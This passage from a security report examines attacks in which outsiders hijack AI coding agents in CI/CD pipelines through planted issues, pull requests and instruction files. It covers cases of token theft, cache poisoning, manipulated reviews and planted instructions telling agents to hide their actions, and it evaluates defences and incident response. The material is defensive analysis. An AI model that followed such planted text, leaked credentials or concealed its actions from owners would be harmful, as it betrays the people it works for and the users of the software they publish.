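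That is a reasonable reading of the Marimo and Hugging Face cases, though it rests on only two intrusions. It also suggests that AI helps attackers most when the systems are unfamiliar and each step depends on the last. AI adds much less when thousands of repositories have the same flaw, because a script can exploit that flaw everywhere without making any decisions.

### Where speed mattered, and where it didn't

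The times below have different start and end points, so they can't be ranked from fastest to slowest. "Unknown" means there is no public evidence of whether an AI chose the attacker's steps.

| Attack | What the clock measures | Time | Did an AI choose the steps? | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal intrusions in 2025 | First access to the next system, on average | 29 minutes | Sometimes | Varies |
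| Mitiga's coding-test case | Reading the planted text to sending out the findings | 1 minute 51 seconds | Yes, a hijacked agent | Speed |
| Marimo | First use of the Amazon key to the last database query | Under 6 minutes | Probably | Speed |
| Marimo | Whole intrusion | 69 minutes | Partly, at least | A 48-minute pause |
| TanStack | Publishing 84 malicious versions | About 6 minutes | No, a script | Speed, after a wait for maintainers |
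| Trivy | Attacker's code running to first known use of the stolen token | 19 minutes | According to the attacker | A token that didn't expire |
| awesome-go | First to last of six attempts | 18 hours | According to the attacker | Failed attempts and slow response |
| DataDog | Attack to emergency fix | Under 9 hours | According to the attacker | Response |
| Hugging Face | First pod to control of several clusters | Under 13 hours | Yes | Slow response |
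| Cline | Malicious issue to the nightly job | About 22 hours | Only the first step | Waiting |
| Coder's registry | Altered modules online | About 14 hours | Unknown | Slow response |
| UNC6426 | Stolen developer token to full control of the cloud account | Under 72 hours | Unknown | Excessive permissions |

A maintainer alerted as soon as Mitiga's hijacked agent started work would have had less than two minutes to read the alert and stop the agent. The last stage of the Marimo intrusion left little more time. Even a well-staffed security team would probably have been too late in both cases unless software could block the action automatically.

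In the TanStack attack, the release left almost no time to react, but the poisoned cache had sat unused since the day before. An owner who had checked the cache then could have prevented the release.

In most of the longer cases, the defenders had enough time to respond but didn't use it. At awesome-go, the vulnerable workflow was still running at the sixth attempt, 18 hours after the first. DataDog fixed its workflow within nine hours, in time to prevent another attempt, though not to stop any code that had already run. At Hugging Face, an alert that paged someone when the agents first ran code in the pod would have given the company almost five hours before the agents took over the underlying machines.

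## How does this differ from traditional lateral movement?

A traditional intruder moves through a company by logging in to one computer after another. Someone who hijacks a pipeline agent moves mainly through storage that workflows share and services that trust each other, and may get far without logging in to any of the victim's machines. The damage can be the same, but the defender has to look for it in different places.

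### From a phished workstation to the domain controller

Many companies run their office computers as a Windows domain, in which a central server, the domain controller, checks everyone's logins. A typical intrusion goes like this:

1. The attacker emails an employee a malicious file. Opening it installs a program that regularly contacts the attacker's server for orders.
2. The attacker copies the password hashes in the workstation's memory. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and one of these belongs to a technician who recently logged in to fix a fault.
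3. Some Windows login methods accept the hash as proof of identity. The attacker uses it to log in to a file server as the technician, without ever learning the password. MITRE's catalogue lists this as "pass the hash".
4. The attacker repeats the process on each new machine until one of them yields a domain administrator's hash.
5. The attacker logs in to the domain controller and can then impersonate anyone in the company.

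CISA (2023), the American government's cybersecurity agency, published an account of a similar attack by its own red team, testers who break into an organisation with its consent. The team went after login tickets, which a Windows network issues so that users don't have to keep retyping their passwords. A document server at one site had a risky setting that made it store the tickets of everyone who connected to it. Anyone with an ordinary account could look up who administered that server, and the team sent those administrators phishing emails. One administrator opened the payload, which gave the team a lasting foothold on that person's workstation.

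The team moved from a phished workstation to a misconfigured server and took over the domain controller, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Shares Advice to Improve Networks' Monitoring and Hardening*. It then used forged credentials to move to other machines.

### The two attacks side by side

| Stage | Traditional intrusion | Hijacked pipeline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An employee opens a malicious file | The agent reads an outsider's issue, pull request, instruction file or web page |
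| Credentials | Hashes or tickets from each machine's memory | The job's repository token, the model provider's key and any other secrets in the job |
| Path | Remote logins from one machine to the next | Shared caches, tokens that other services accept, cloud roles that trust the pipeline, published packages |
| Tools | Windows' own administration tools, often with added malware | The agent's shell and GitHub tools, sometimes with a downloaded script |
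| Persistence | A program that restarts with the machine, or a new account | An edited workflow or instruction file, a poisoned cache, or a stolen key that still works |
| Traces | Logins, new programs and odd connections, on machines that still exist afterwards | Job logs, GitHub's records and perhaps a transcript, but usually no machine to examine |
| Containment | Disconnect the affected machines and reset passwords | Disable the workflow, revoke every credential within reach, clear the caches and check everything the pipeline published |

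The difference in path matters most for defence. A traditional intruder needs a network connection to the next machine to log in to it, so companies divide their networks into segments that can't freely connect. CISA recommends this in another advisory to impede lateral movement. Segmentation would not have helped Cline, because the issue-sorting runner and the nightly runner only used GitHub's cache and never had to connect to each other.

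In traditional lateral movement, an intruder needs both a network route and an identity. CISA's red team, for example, chose its victims by looking up whose accounts could administer a server, and a connection to that server would have been of little use without such an account. In a pipeline, the route is usually open already because GitHub, npm and the cloud providers accept connections from the public internet, so the intruder's movement depends almost entirely on identity.

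In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast for AI applications in general. They write that traditional malware spreads through network flaws, stolen credentials or trust between systems, while malicious prompts spread through shared data, messaging channels and the broad permissions of AI agents. They list lateral movement in 11 of the 36 incidents and studies in their table. That count is generous by MITRE's standard, which requires entering and controlling a remote system. In one of the 11, Devin, a coding agent, exposed a service on its machine to the outside, which may let an attacker in but doesn't put them on a second system.

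A hijacker also doesn't have to log in to the victim's systems at first, because the runner already holds the owner's credentials. This changes once the attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere, as someone did to publish Cline's unauthorised release. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, treats manipulating an authorised agent and reusing a stolen token as separate threats. The distinction matters in practice because revoking a token stops the thief but leaves the agent open to the next planted issue.

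A hijacked agent's permissions allow most of its actions. Traditional intruders also try to blend in, and MITRE notes that using legitimate credentials and the system's own tools may be stealthier than installing malware. But their activity can still look unusual for the account they use, as when a technician's account logs in to forty servers at night. A hijacked agent uses its usual account on its usual type of runner, and it acts at its usual time, minutes after an issue arrives.

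### How well the confused deputy fits

Security researchers often call a hijacked agent a "confused deputy", meaning a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. A customer learned the billing file's name and named it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the bills.

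Hardy finds no faulty line of code to blame. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. An issue-sorting workflow can go wrong in the same way when its owner adds a secret or a shell to a job that was harmless without one.

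His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler.

PromptPwnd closely resembles this story. An outsider who couldn't read the workflow's keys got Gemini to publish them with the owner's repository token. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the classic case: the agent's decision depends on its prompt and partly on chance, its authority comes through a chain of people and programs, and the attacker's request is buried in content instead of arriving as an explicit call.

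In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finances, but not the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm which program is calling but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

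According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of data leaks through web content, the uncertainty in a traditional confused deputy is about which party the program is serving, while in an agent it is about what the user intended. Capabilities address the first problem better than the second. An agent with a capability to edit a single issue couldn't edit any other, but if it also held a secret, it could still paste the secret into that issue.

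In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that programmers can fix a classic confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, because current models don't separate instructions from data. This makes the problem likely to last but doesn't rule out a future design that solves it.

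*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly. It defines R as the set of permitted pairs of parties and resources. A confused deputy attack occurs when (agent, target) is in R but (user, target) is not, where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. For example, an employee might get an agent to reveal everyone's salaries. A stranger whose issue starts a workflow also fits this definition. A planted web page doesn't, because the owner started the task and may be entitled to everything the agent touched, while the attacker isn't a user of the system.

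A manipulated review fits none of these definitions well, since the agent only gives a bad opinion and doesn't access anything it shouldn't. One of the best matches for Hardy's compiler is the flaw in which Anthropic's action started the programs listed in an outsider's .mcp.json file. In that case, an ordinary program, not the model, took a name from an outsider and acted on it with the owner's authority.

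### What a defender can see

A traditional intrusion can leave signs in many places. Security software on a workstation may detect a program reading passwords from memory. The network may carry traffic at regular intervals to an unfamiliar server, or connections between machines that have no reason to communicate. Windows logs may show one account logging in to many machines.

Traditional lateral movement can still go unnoticed. Industrial Cyber's *CISA red team shares key findings to improve network monitoring and hardening* quotes the advisory's finding that the organisation failed to detect the red team's lateral movement, persistence or control traffic. It had intrusion detection, endpoint protection, web proxy logs and Windows event logs, and missed the activity in all four. It also didn't respond to most of the team's actions in a later phase of the exercise. Assuming that defenders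 always detect traditional lateral movement would therefore exaggerate how much visibility they lose in a pipeline.

Endpoint signals are weaker on a runner. A hijacked agent's commands can look as ordinary there as they did on the developer's computer in Mitiga's case. GitHub also discards the runners it hosts when a job ends, so an investigator can't examine the disk later.

In network traffic, a connection to an unknown server can stand out, but a secret sent through GitHub doesn't. The audit log records the action under the name of the bot or the token's owner. The most useful clue may be activity that doesn't fit the agent's job, such as an issue-sorting bot installing a package or a workflow suddenly saving gigabytes to the cache.

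CISA's second advisory recommends recording what normal traffic, programs and logins look like, then investigating anything that departs from that baseline. This works well for a script that runs the same eight commands every time. An agent chooses different commands for different issues, so its baseline is wider and a malicious command is more likely to fall inside it.

David C suggests logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, and responding to failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. This would catch some attackers, but an outsider can use a public workflow file to build a copy and rehearse there, as Khan did with Cline's workflow. The failed attempts then appear in the outsider's own logs rather than the target's.

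### What an agent's transcript can establish

A transcript records what the agent read, what it wrote and which tools it called. It can include the attacker's instructions in ordinary language, which investigators seldom get from a traditional intrusion. In GitInject, Isbarov and colleagues used Gemini's debug log to confirm that the harness had loaded the planted GEMINI.md as trusted memory before the review began. They could not have learned this from the published comment.

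Khan's test against Cline's workflow shows the limits of such a record. His transcript contains Claude's request to install a package from a particular commit, with the innocent description "Install cline-agent-helper package". Claude also asked for only the first 50 lines of the output. The transcript doesn't show what the package's installation script did, because the script ran outside the conversation. Khan had turned on debug logging in his copy, so an owner with ordinary settings might have even less information.

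The agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. In both Mitiga's case and NVIDIA's test, the planted text instructed the agent not to mention what it had done. A record of tool calls kept by the harness is more reliable, as long as the agent can't edit or delete it.

Even with a complete record, investigators may not be able to tell why the agent acted. The record can show that a planted sentence came before a command, but the model might have run the command anyway. Running the session again can help, though a model's answers vary and the provider may have changed the model since. A manipulated review leaves no harmful action to find, so almost the only option is to repeat the review without the suspect file, as Isbarov and colleagues did.

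### Old weaknesses or a new kind of attack?

Khan writes that the components of the Cline attack "are not new". Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also describes it as a new combination of familiar techniques. Outsiders could already get a pipeline to run their code by changing files it read, which security researchers call poisoned pipeline execution. Isbarov and colleagues note that by 2022 researchers had examined 2.7 million workflow files for misused permissions and exposed secrets.

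The best evidence for this view comes from attacks that reached similar targets without hijacking an AI agent. Khan used an ordinary workflow flaw to poison a cache in an Angular repository and steal a bot's token. In the hackerbot-claw campaign, probably five attacks through such flaws succeeded, and the one attempt to hijack an AI reviewer failed.

The opposing case starts with how the attacker gets in. Wang and colleagues argue that neither script injection nor ordinary prompt injection fully describes what happens when an outsider's text reaches a pipeline agent. Earlier security scanners follow data through fixed scripts and don't account for what a model may do with that text. The team's scanner found 343 previously unreported exploitable cases.

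Wang and colleagues also examined 1,033 workflow components listed or described as AI-assisted and found that only 21 had a setting for who may start them. Of the 1,033 components, 301 turned out not to use a language model, but even if all 21 were among the other 732, the share would be under 3 per cent. The count relies on a model's reading of each component's published settings, so it could miss a check built into the code.

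A hijacked agent can also adapt as it works. Liu and colleagues describe a hijacked coding assistant that they had told to find cloud credentials. It first searched the whole disk, identified this as inefficient, and narrowed the search to the user's home folder. They argue that the attacker needs only to state a goal. This is one anecdote from a developer's editor, so it doesn't show how often pipeline agents adapt. This flexibility can also work against an attacker because a model, unlike a shell, may refuse a request it identifies as malicious.

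Whether plain language lets less skilled people carry out an attack depends on their goal. GitLost required no code, only a convincing message from a supposed sales executive. The Cline attack required a plausible issue title, then a way to poison a cache and hijack a release job. Khan's public tool automates those last two steps, and he says it needs little more than a configuration file. Ready-made attack software has been lowering the skill required for decades, with or without AI.

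The known-weakness view explains Clinejection better than it explains the manipulated review. In Clinejection, the model only installed a package, and ordinary flaws allowed the rest of the attack. The manipulated review needed only a paragraph of planted guidance, so an owner who had fixed every workflow mistake known in 2022 could still have accepted the code.

### Which term fits which step

Isbarov and colleagues sorted their GitInject results by MITRE's categories. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 10 cases of credential access, 5 of 6 of defence evasion, 1 of 3 of discovery and 4 of 4 of impact. No results fell under lateral movement, which makes sense because each test ended with the first job. Stealing a key from the runner where the agent works doesn't move the attacker to another system.

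The term "lateral movement" fits when the attacker gains control of another system. In the Cline attack, that would be when the nightly runner restored the poisoned cache. MITRE's entry for tainting shared content describes almost the same thing, except that a user opens the infected file in MITRE's version, while the nightly job needed no user. The term also fits UNC6426's step from GitHub to the victim's Amazon account.

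"Privilege escalation" is the more exact term when the attacker obtains stronger permissions. CISA, quoting MITRE, defines it as gaining "higher-level permissions on a system or network". RyotaK did this by exchanging a job's identity token for one that could write to code and workflows. Brodt and colleagues instead use the term for getting a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. Using it both ways invites confusion in a pipeline, where a model can be made to break its rules without its token gaining any permissions, or the reverse.

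The term "supply-chain attack" is accurate only once the harm reaches the software's users. Snyk applies it to the whole Cline attack, but the breach was confined to Cline's own systems and accounts until someone published the unauthorised release. GitLost was not a supply-chain attack, because the agent exposed a private document and changed no software.

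## Which defences reduce the harm, and what do they cost?

The least disruptive defences against a hijacked agent are those that protect secrets. Changing a few lines in a workflow file can keep many credentials out of the agent's reach and leave it nearly as useful as before. Protecting the agent's judgement is more disruptive, because a misled AI reviewer can do harm without stealing a key or running a forbidden command. To prevent that, the repository's owner has to refuse submissions from outsiders or have a person read them.

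### What GitInject's countermeasures stopped

Isbarov and colleagues measured this trade-off for several defences. They ran nine of GitInject's attacks and five ordinary review tasks five times each under every defence. The review tasks included finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting outdated documentation. The researchers left out the two attacks that arrive through issues because all the defences in the comparison govern pull requests.

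| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Don't store the checkout token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the billing attack |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four manipulated reviews, the billing attack |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Theft and review manipulation through pull-request text, the billing attack |
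| Accept only trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this suite |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, though the agent can't merge |
| Cheap combination (token, tools and Markdown measures) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One manipulated review, the billing attack |
| Cheap combination plus trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this suite |

Only the token measure had no drawback in the tests. It is a one-line setting, `persist-credentials: false`, that stops the checkout step from leaving the repository token on disk, and it blocked three thefts. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an AI agent. A workflow that later pushes code needs another way to supply the token, but this didn't affect any of the five tasks.

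For projects that review outside contributions automatically, the researchers recommend restricting tools and removing Markdown files as a baseline. Each measure alone caused one task to fail, and combining them also caused only one failure, so they apparently break the same task. The combination still leaves the reviewer open to a misleading pull-request description.

Adding the author filter stopped the last two attacks, but the filter would have stopped all nine by itself because every attack came from an account outside the trusted list. The drop to zero successful attacks therefore reflects the choice of test attacks more than the strength of the filter. The estimates of how much the defences reduce task performance are also rough. There were only five tasks, so one failure lowers the score by 20 percentage points, and none of them was a repair job that needs a shell.

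The advice-only setting keeps the agent from merging a malicious change by itself, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking a credential or telling a maintainer that flawed code is safe. The setting looks useless in the table because the researchers counted a manipulated review as a successful attack even if nobody merged the code.

Most of these measures don't stop the billing attack, because it needs only a call to the model. An owner can reject very long descriptions before that call, though this also turns away some large but genuine pull requests. A content filter in front of the agent would also help, but it adds delay and its own cost.

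### Who can start the agent

An author filter starts the agent only for people the project trusts. A company whose contributors are all employees loses little by using one. An open-source project may lose most of the benefit of an automatic reviewer, because outsiders send much of the work that needs reviewing. It would then lose far more than the one task in five that GitInject reports.

The filter has to check who wrote the text as well as who started the job. If a maintainer mentions the agent in a stranger's issue, the maintainer passes the check but the agent reads the stranger's words. The check can also have bugs. RyotaK found that Anthropic's action accepted every GitHub App. Filtering by author also doesn't stop malicious instructions in a web page, a dependency or an instruction file that someone merged earlier.

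Owners used to write these rules into each workflow separately. In June 2026, GitHub began a public preview of central policies that control who can start workflows and which events can start them. An organisation could use them to ban pull_request_target everywhere. The March roadmap, in which GitHub announced the policies, also describes a trial mode that lets owners see which runs a rule would block before they enforce it.

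### What the agent treats as the owner's guidance

Removing Markdown files works because the attacker's CLAUDE.md is gone when the agent starts, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing genuine changes to the documentation. A narrower rule could reject only pull requests that edit instruction files, or replace the outsider's copies of those files with the owner's, as Anthropic's action does.

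All these rules depend on a complete list of the files a harness trusts, and the provider can add to that list with any release. Isbarov and colleagues point out that the Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from files in TOML, a common configuration format, and that Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. They didn't test attacks through either route, but a filter that removes only Markdown would miss both.

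An owner could avoid the list by starting the harness in a folder that contains only the owner's files and supplying the contribution's changed lines as text. The agent would see less of the surrounding code and might review the contribution less well. The outsider's text could still mislead the agent, but most models in GitInject resisted attacks delivered this way.

Other defences change the prompt, for instance by marking outside text so that the model can recognise it. These are easy to add, but they fail if the model ignores the marks. Isbarov and colleagues consider controls that the pipeline enforces harder to bypass, because these still apply when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

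### What the agent can do, and Novee's findings on default settings

Removing the agent's shell access stopped all four credential thefts in GitInject's comparison. The researchers warn that an agent without a shell may still write a malicious file that a later step runs. An agent that repairs failing tests also needs to run them, so without a shell it could do almost none of its job.

A restriction also has to work as written. Elad Meged of Novee Security, which uses AI agents for security testing, attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were running in the vendors' own repositories with default settings. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports his findings, which he presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He attributes the flaws to the harnesses, not the models. A harness would approve a command because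 it looked safe, and a later stage would publish the result by default.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) counts three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Google's and OpenAI's agents, all fixed before Novee published the details. Anthropic's fixes came in rounds. Meged reported a flaw in the default workflow, Anthropic patched it, and he says he learned from each patch where to look next. By the last round he could recover secrets without connecting to a server of his own, writing anything to the repository or leaving a trace in the logs.

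Meged says each patch closed the hole he had reported, and he doesn't call the patches careless. He objects to treating every report as a separate bug when the same assumption keeps failing. Anthropic paid him in each round, which he considers fair, but he thinks a series of bounties can make a problem look solved while the underlying exposure remains. His is the only detailed account of the rounds, and his company sells security testing, but the public records confirm that all three vendors made changes in response.

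INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers one of the Claude Code flaws. The entry, dated 23 June, rates the flaw as medium severity and lists 2.1.163 as the first safe version. Google rated the flaw in its own agent 10.0, the maximum score. The ratings cover different flaws and use different versions of the scoring system, so they don't show that Google's agent was less safe overall.

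Google published its advisory on 24 April, and OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces it. It announces two changes to the Gemini CLI:

- In automated runs, the tool used to trust the folder it was working in and load its configuration. An owner now has to declare the folder trusted.
- In the mode that approves every tool call automatically, the tool used to ignore the owner's detailed list of permitted commands. It now enforces the list.

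Before the second change, some owners had written sensible restrictions that had no effect. Both changes can break existing workflows, and Google warns that some may fail silently. Google's action installs the newest version of the CLI by default, so most projects received the fix automatically. Projects that had pinned the version, usually a good precaution against malicious updates, had to upgrade manually to 0.39.1 or later.

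Google tells owners whose workflows handle untrusted text to harden the workflow first and then set a variable that marks the folder as trusted. The variable itself adds no protection, so anyone who sets it only to get a broken workflow running again brings back the old risk.

OpenAI hardened its Codex workflow by separating the stages, according to eSecurity Planet. That protects OpenAI's repository, but other projects that run several agents in the same workspace have to make the change themselves. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar risky configurations in more than 100 public repositories, though there is no evidence that anyone attacked those projects.

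Meged's advice is to follow the agent's output, and any file it can change, to every later stage that has different permissions. An issue-sorting workflow could apply this as follows:

1. The agent runs in a job with no shell and no permission to write to the repository.
2. It returns up to three labels.
3. A script in a separate job compares them with a fixed list and discards anything else.
4. The script attaches the remaining labels, using a token that can edit issues.

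An attacker who controls this agent can make it choose the wrong labels but can't use them to publish a secret. The drawback is that the agent can no longer write a helpful reply to the person who reported the bug. The design also assumes that no later script treats a label as permission to merge or release something.

### Which credentials are present

Removing secrets that a job doesn't need prevents them from leaking from it, and takes only the time to find out which steps use them. The model provider's key is harder to remove because the harness needs it. Giving each repository its own key, with a spending limit where the provider offers one, at least reduces the damage if a key is stolen.

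Short-lived tokens help when a thief can't use them immediately. In a summary of its security changes up to July 2026, GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from the pipeline the most useful step an owner can take. npm's trusted publishing, the OIDC system that Cline adopted after its breach, is one way to do this. GitHub now also lets Copilot's command-line agent run with the job's own repository token, so owners no longer have to store a personal access token for it.

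These tokens offer little protection while a compromised job is still running, as the TanStack attack showed. A project therefore also has to keep outside files away from its release job.

The simplest defence is for the release job to download fresh dependencies and never restore a shared cache. This makes releases slower, but most projects publish far less often than they run tests. GitHub also automatically restricts outsiders' access to the cache, which helps even projects that change nothing. A newer setting, cache-mode, lets an owner limit access for a single workflow or job. An owner could use it to make the cache read-only for an agent that runs on a push or a schedule, which the automatic restriction doesn't cover.

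Separate publishing identities for nightly and production releases would have protected Cline's production versions. However, the project would have to maintain a second listing, and users would have to switch products to move between nightly and production releases.

npm has also added staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it with a second login factor. A stolen token is then not enough to release a package. The feature would have held back both Cline's unauthorised release and TanStack's malicious versions, provided that the maintainers had turned it on and didn't approve them by mistake. It appeared in May 2026, the month of the TanStack attack. Projects that release automatically several times a day would feel the cost most.

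The default settings in npm version 12 would have interrupted the Cline attack much earlier. They block installation scripts and packages fetched directly from a Git address, though owners can allow particular scripts again. An attacker might still persuade an agent with an unrestricted shell to download and run a script another way, so the new defaults make the attack harder but don't replace limits on the agent's tools.

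For projects that install other people's software, waiting a short time before adopting new versions is an easy precaution. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits until a version has been available for three days before proposing it. That is far longer than Cline's unauthorised release stayed up or TanStack's malicious packages went unnoticed. Security updates skip the wait, so urgent fixes arrive quickly but without this protection.

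### Where output can go

An outbound filter can stop a hijacked agent from sending secrets to an unfamiliar server. GitHub's standard runners had no general outbound filter when the company wrote its roadmap, but organisations could already get one in other ways. GitHub (2024) offered runners inside a customer's private Azure network, where the customer's firewall rules apply. StepSecurity sells a tool that blocks unapproved connections. *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners* (Kurmi, 2026) announced that the tool now works on all three operating systems GitHub's runners use.

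The main drawback is the work of maintaining the list of allowed addresses. A build may download files from dozens of places, and a missing address makes it fail. A long list isn't safe either, because an attacker may be able to publish or receive data on a site the owner trusts. Guan stole data from Copilot this way, despite its filter.

Unlike Copilot's filter, the firewall on GitHub's roadmap would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker with full control of the runner couldn't turn it off. Owners could also restrict the type of web request, perhaps letting a job fetch pages but not submit data. That would make it harder to post a secret as a comment, although a request that only fetches a page can still carry data in its address.

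### How much of GitHub's roadmap had arrived by July

The roadmap gave target dates, counted from 26 March 2026. The status column uses GitHub's July summary and its product announcements.

| Planned feature | First target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who and what can start workflows | Public preview in 3 to 6 months | In public preview since June |
| Outbound firewall | Public preview in 6 to 9 months | Technical preview that records traffic but doesn't block it |
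| Secrets limited to particular workflows, branches or environments | Public preview in 3 to 6 months | Not in the July summary |
| Separate permission to manage secrets | General release in 3 to 6 months | Not in the July summary |
| Fixed versions for every component a workflow uses | Public preview in 3 to 6 months | Not in the July summary |
| Live record of workflow activity | Public preview in 3 to 6 months | Not in the July summary |

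None of these was overdue in July, and a summary of selected changes may omit some features. But the firewall can't stop a theft while it only records traffic, and owners can't assume that GitHub limits each secret to one workflow.

Scoped secrets would help most against planted workflows. GitHub says that a modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive the credentials, which would have hindered campaigns such as GhostAction and Gheist. Scoped secrets would help less against a hijacked agent in an approved workflow, because that workflow would still receive its usual secrets. To limit the harm there, the owner would have to give the agent's workflow fewer secrets.

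Some controls are already available. GitHub (2026) extended to all its plans a setting that limits which actions and reusable workflows a repository can run. The setting can block unapproved components, but it doesn't restrict the commands an approved agent runs.

### Protecting infrastructure code

Terraform can run an attacker's code while it computes a plan, so reviewing the finished plan is too late to stop that code from stealing secrets. The measures below split the work among different credentials and checks.

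| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only identity for planning | Code that runs during a plan can't use that identity to change the infrastructure | The code may still read the state file and its secrets |
| Approval of a saved plan | Terraform can't apply a different set of changes from the one that the reviewer saw | Someone has to make a new plan if the infrastructure changes first, and the saved file may contain passwords |
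| Modules pinned to a commit | The module's host can't substitute other code | Someone has to update each module by hand |
| Policy checks outside the agent | The agent can't relax the rules that apply to its own changes | The rules need upkeep and block some legitimate work |
| Alerts on permissions and logging | An attacker has less time before someone notices | The harmful change has already happened |

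The read-only identity should be able to open only the state file for the project it is planning. The write credential should not be on the planning machine, because separating the two roles achieves nothing if a script there can read it. The owner can also delay planning for outside contributions until someone has looked at the changed files, though this makes contributors wait.

A saved plan ensures that Terraform carries out the changes someone approved, but a careless reviewer can still approve a dangerous one. The pipeline should keep the plan file in protected storage for as short a time as possible.

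Pinning a module to a commit is stricter than giving a version number, because Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents. Terraform accepts a commit only for modules that it fetches from a Git repository, so a company that uses a registry would have to change the module's source address to point to the repository. A Coder customer who had done this would have bypassed the altered registry. Modules can load other modules, and those need pins too.

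Policy checks should run at two points. Before planning, a simple check of the files can reject external data sources, unknown providers and unpinned modules. After planning, another can look for new administrator roles, firewall rules open to everyone and disabled logs. The rules and the workflow that runs them belong in a repository that the agent can't edit. Otherwise the agent could add an exception in the same pull request as a malicious change.

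The deployment identity should also lack permission to create administrator roles or turn off audit logs, unless the project needs it. UNC6426 used a deployment role with this kind of permission to make itself an administrator. Legitimate changes of this kind would then need a separate, more closely guarded process. Alerts are a useful backup if they come from the cloud provider's records and go to an account that the pipeline can't change.

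### After a breach

The order of the response matters, because a pipeline that still contains an attacker's files can leak the replacement credentials as well. A safe sequence is:

1. Disable the affected workflow and any release job that loads its files.
2. Revoke every credential that the job or those later jobs could use.
3. Delete the caches, and check workflows, instruction files, branches and tags for changes.
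4. Create new credentials and restart the jobs.
5. Try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work, and check everything published since the attack began.

Trying the old credentials would have caught the npm token that Cline failed to revoke.

GitHub has made it faster to revoke some credentials. Since June 2026, members and administrators of an enterprise account have been able to revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials at once. A separate service lets anyone who finds a leaked personal access token have it revoked, and since March it has also accepted tokens from GitHub Apps and other connected applications. Revoking everything stops any legitimate automation that uses those credentials, so a team should know beforehand how to restore it. GitHub's tools don't replace keys for a cloud account or a model provider.

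Investigators need records that the attacker can't delete. The live activity record on GitHub's roadmap would send details of each job to the owner's storage in near real time. Until it is available, an owner can have the harness send its list of tool calls to a separate system. Those records may contain secrets, so they need the same protection as the credentials.

### When human approval helps

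A project can require a maintainer to approve an outsider's workflow run before any job starts. Refusing the run stops every attack in GitInject because the agent never runs, but approving it does not restrict what the agent can do. Isbarov and colleagues therefore exclude the approval requirement from their comparison and treat it as a different service, in which a person has to look at each contribution before the automation begins.

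The value of human approval depends on what the approver sees. GitInject's planted note about which team reviews security code could pass for normal guidance, and a hidden comment like the one in the Copilot attack wouldn't be visible. An approval screen should show the raw text and highlight any change to an instruction or configuration file. The owner should also test that the approval rule covers the event that starts the agent.

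Approving each command gives developers more control but quickly becomes tiring. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, current in 2026, notes that many developers let their coding agents accept actions automatically, which leaves the agents with the developer's full permissions and little supervision. The cheat sheet is professional advice, not a government rule.

Shortcuts for approving an agent's actions can also leak secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes a feature that saves a developer's approvals in a local settings file. The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in places such as the projects' histories and saved agent conversations. A control meant to keep people in charge had exposed secrets without an attacker having to hijack an agent.

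Approving the result is less tiring, because a person decides once whether to merge, publish or apply a change. It can stop a malicious release even after an attacker has taken over the agent, but it can't recover a secret the agent has already sent out. GitHub has a related check that lets workflows run on pull requests from its own coding bot only after a user approves, according to its *actions Archives*, a feed of product announcements.

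The person also has to read the change itself, not just an agent's summary of it. Projects with too few reviewers to examine every line can look most closely at changes to workflow files, instruction files, cloud permissions and releases, where one mistaken approval can affect many other systems.
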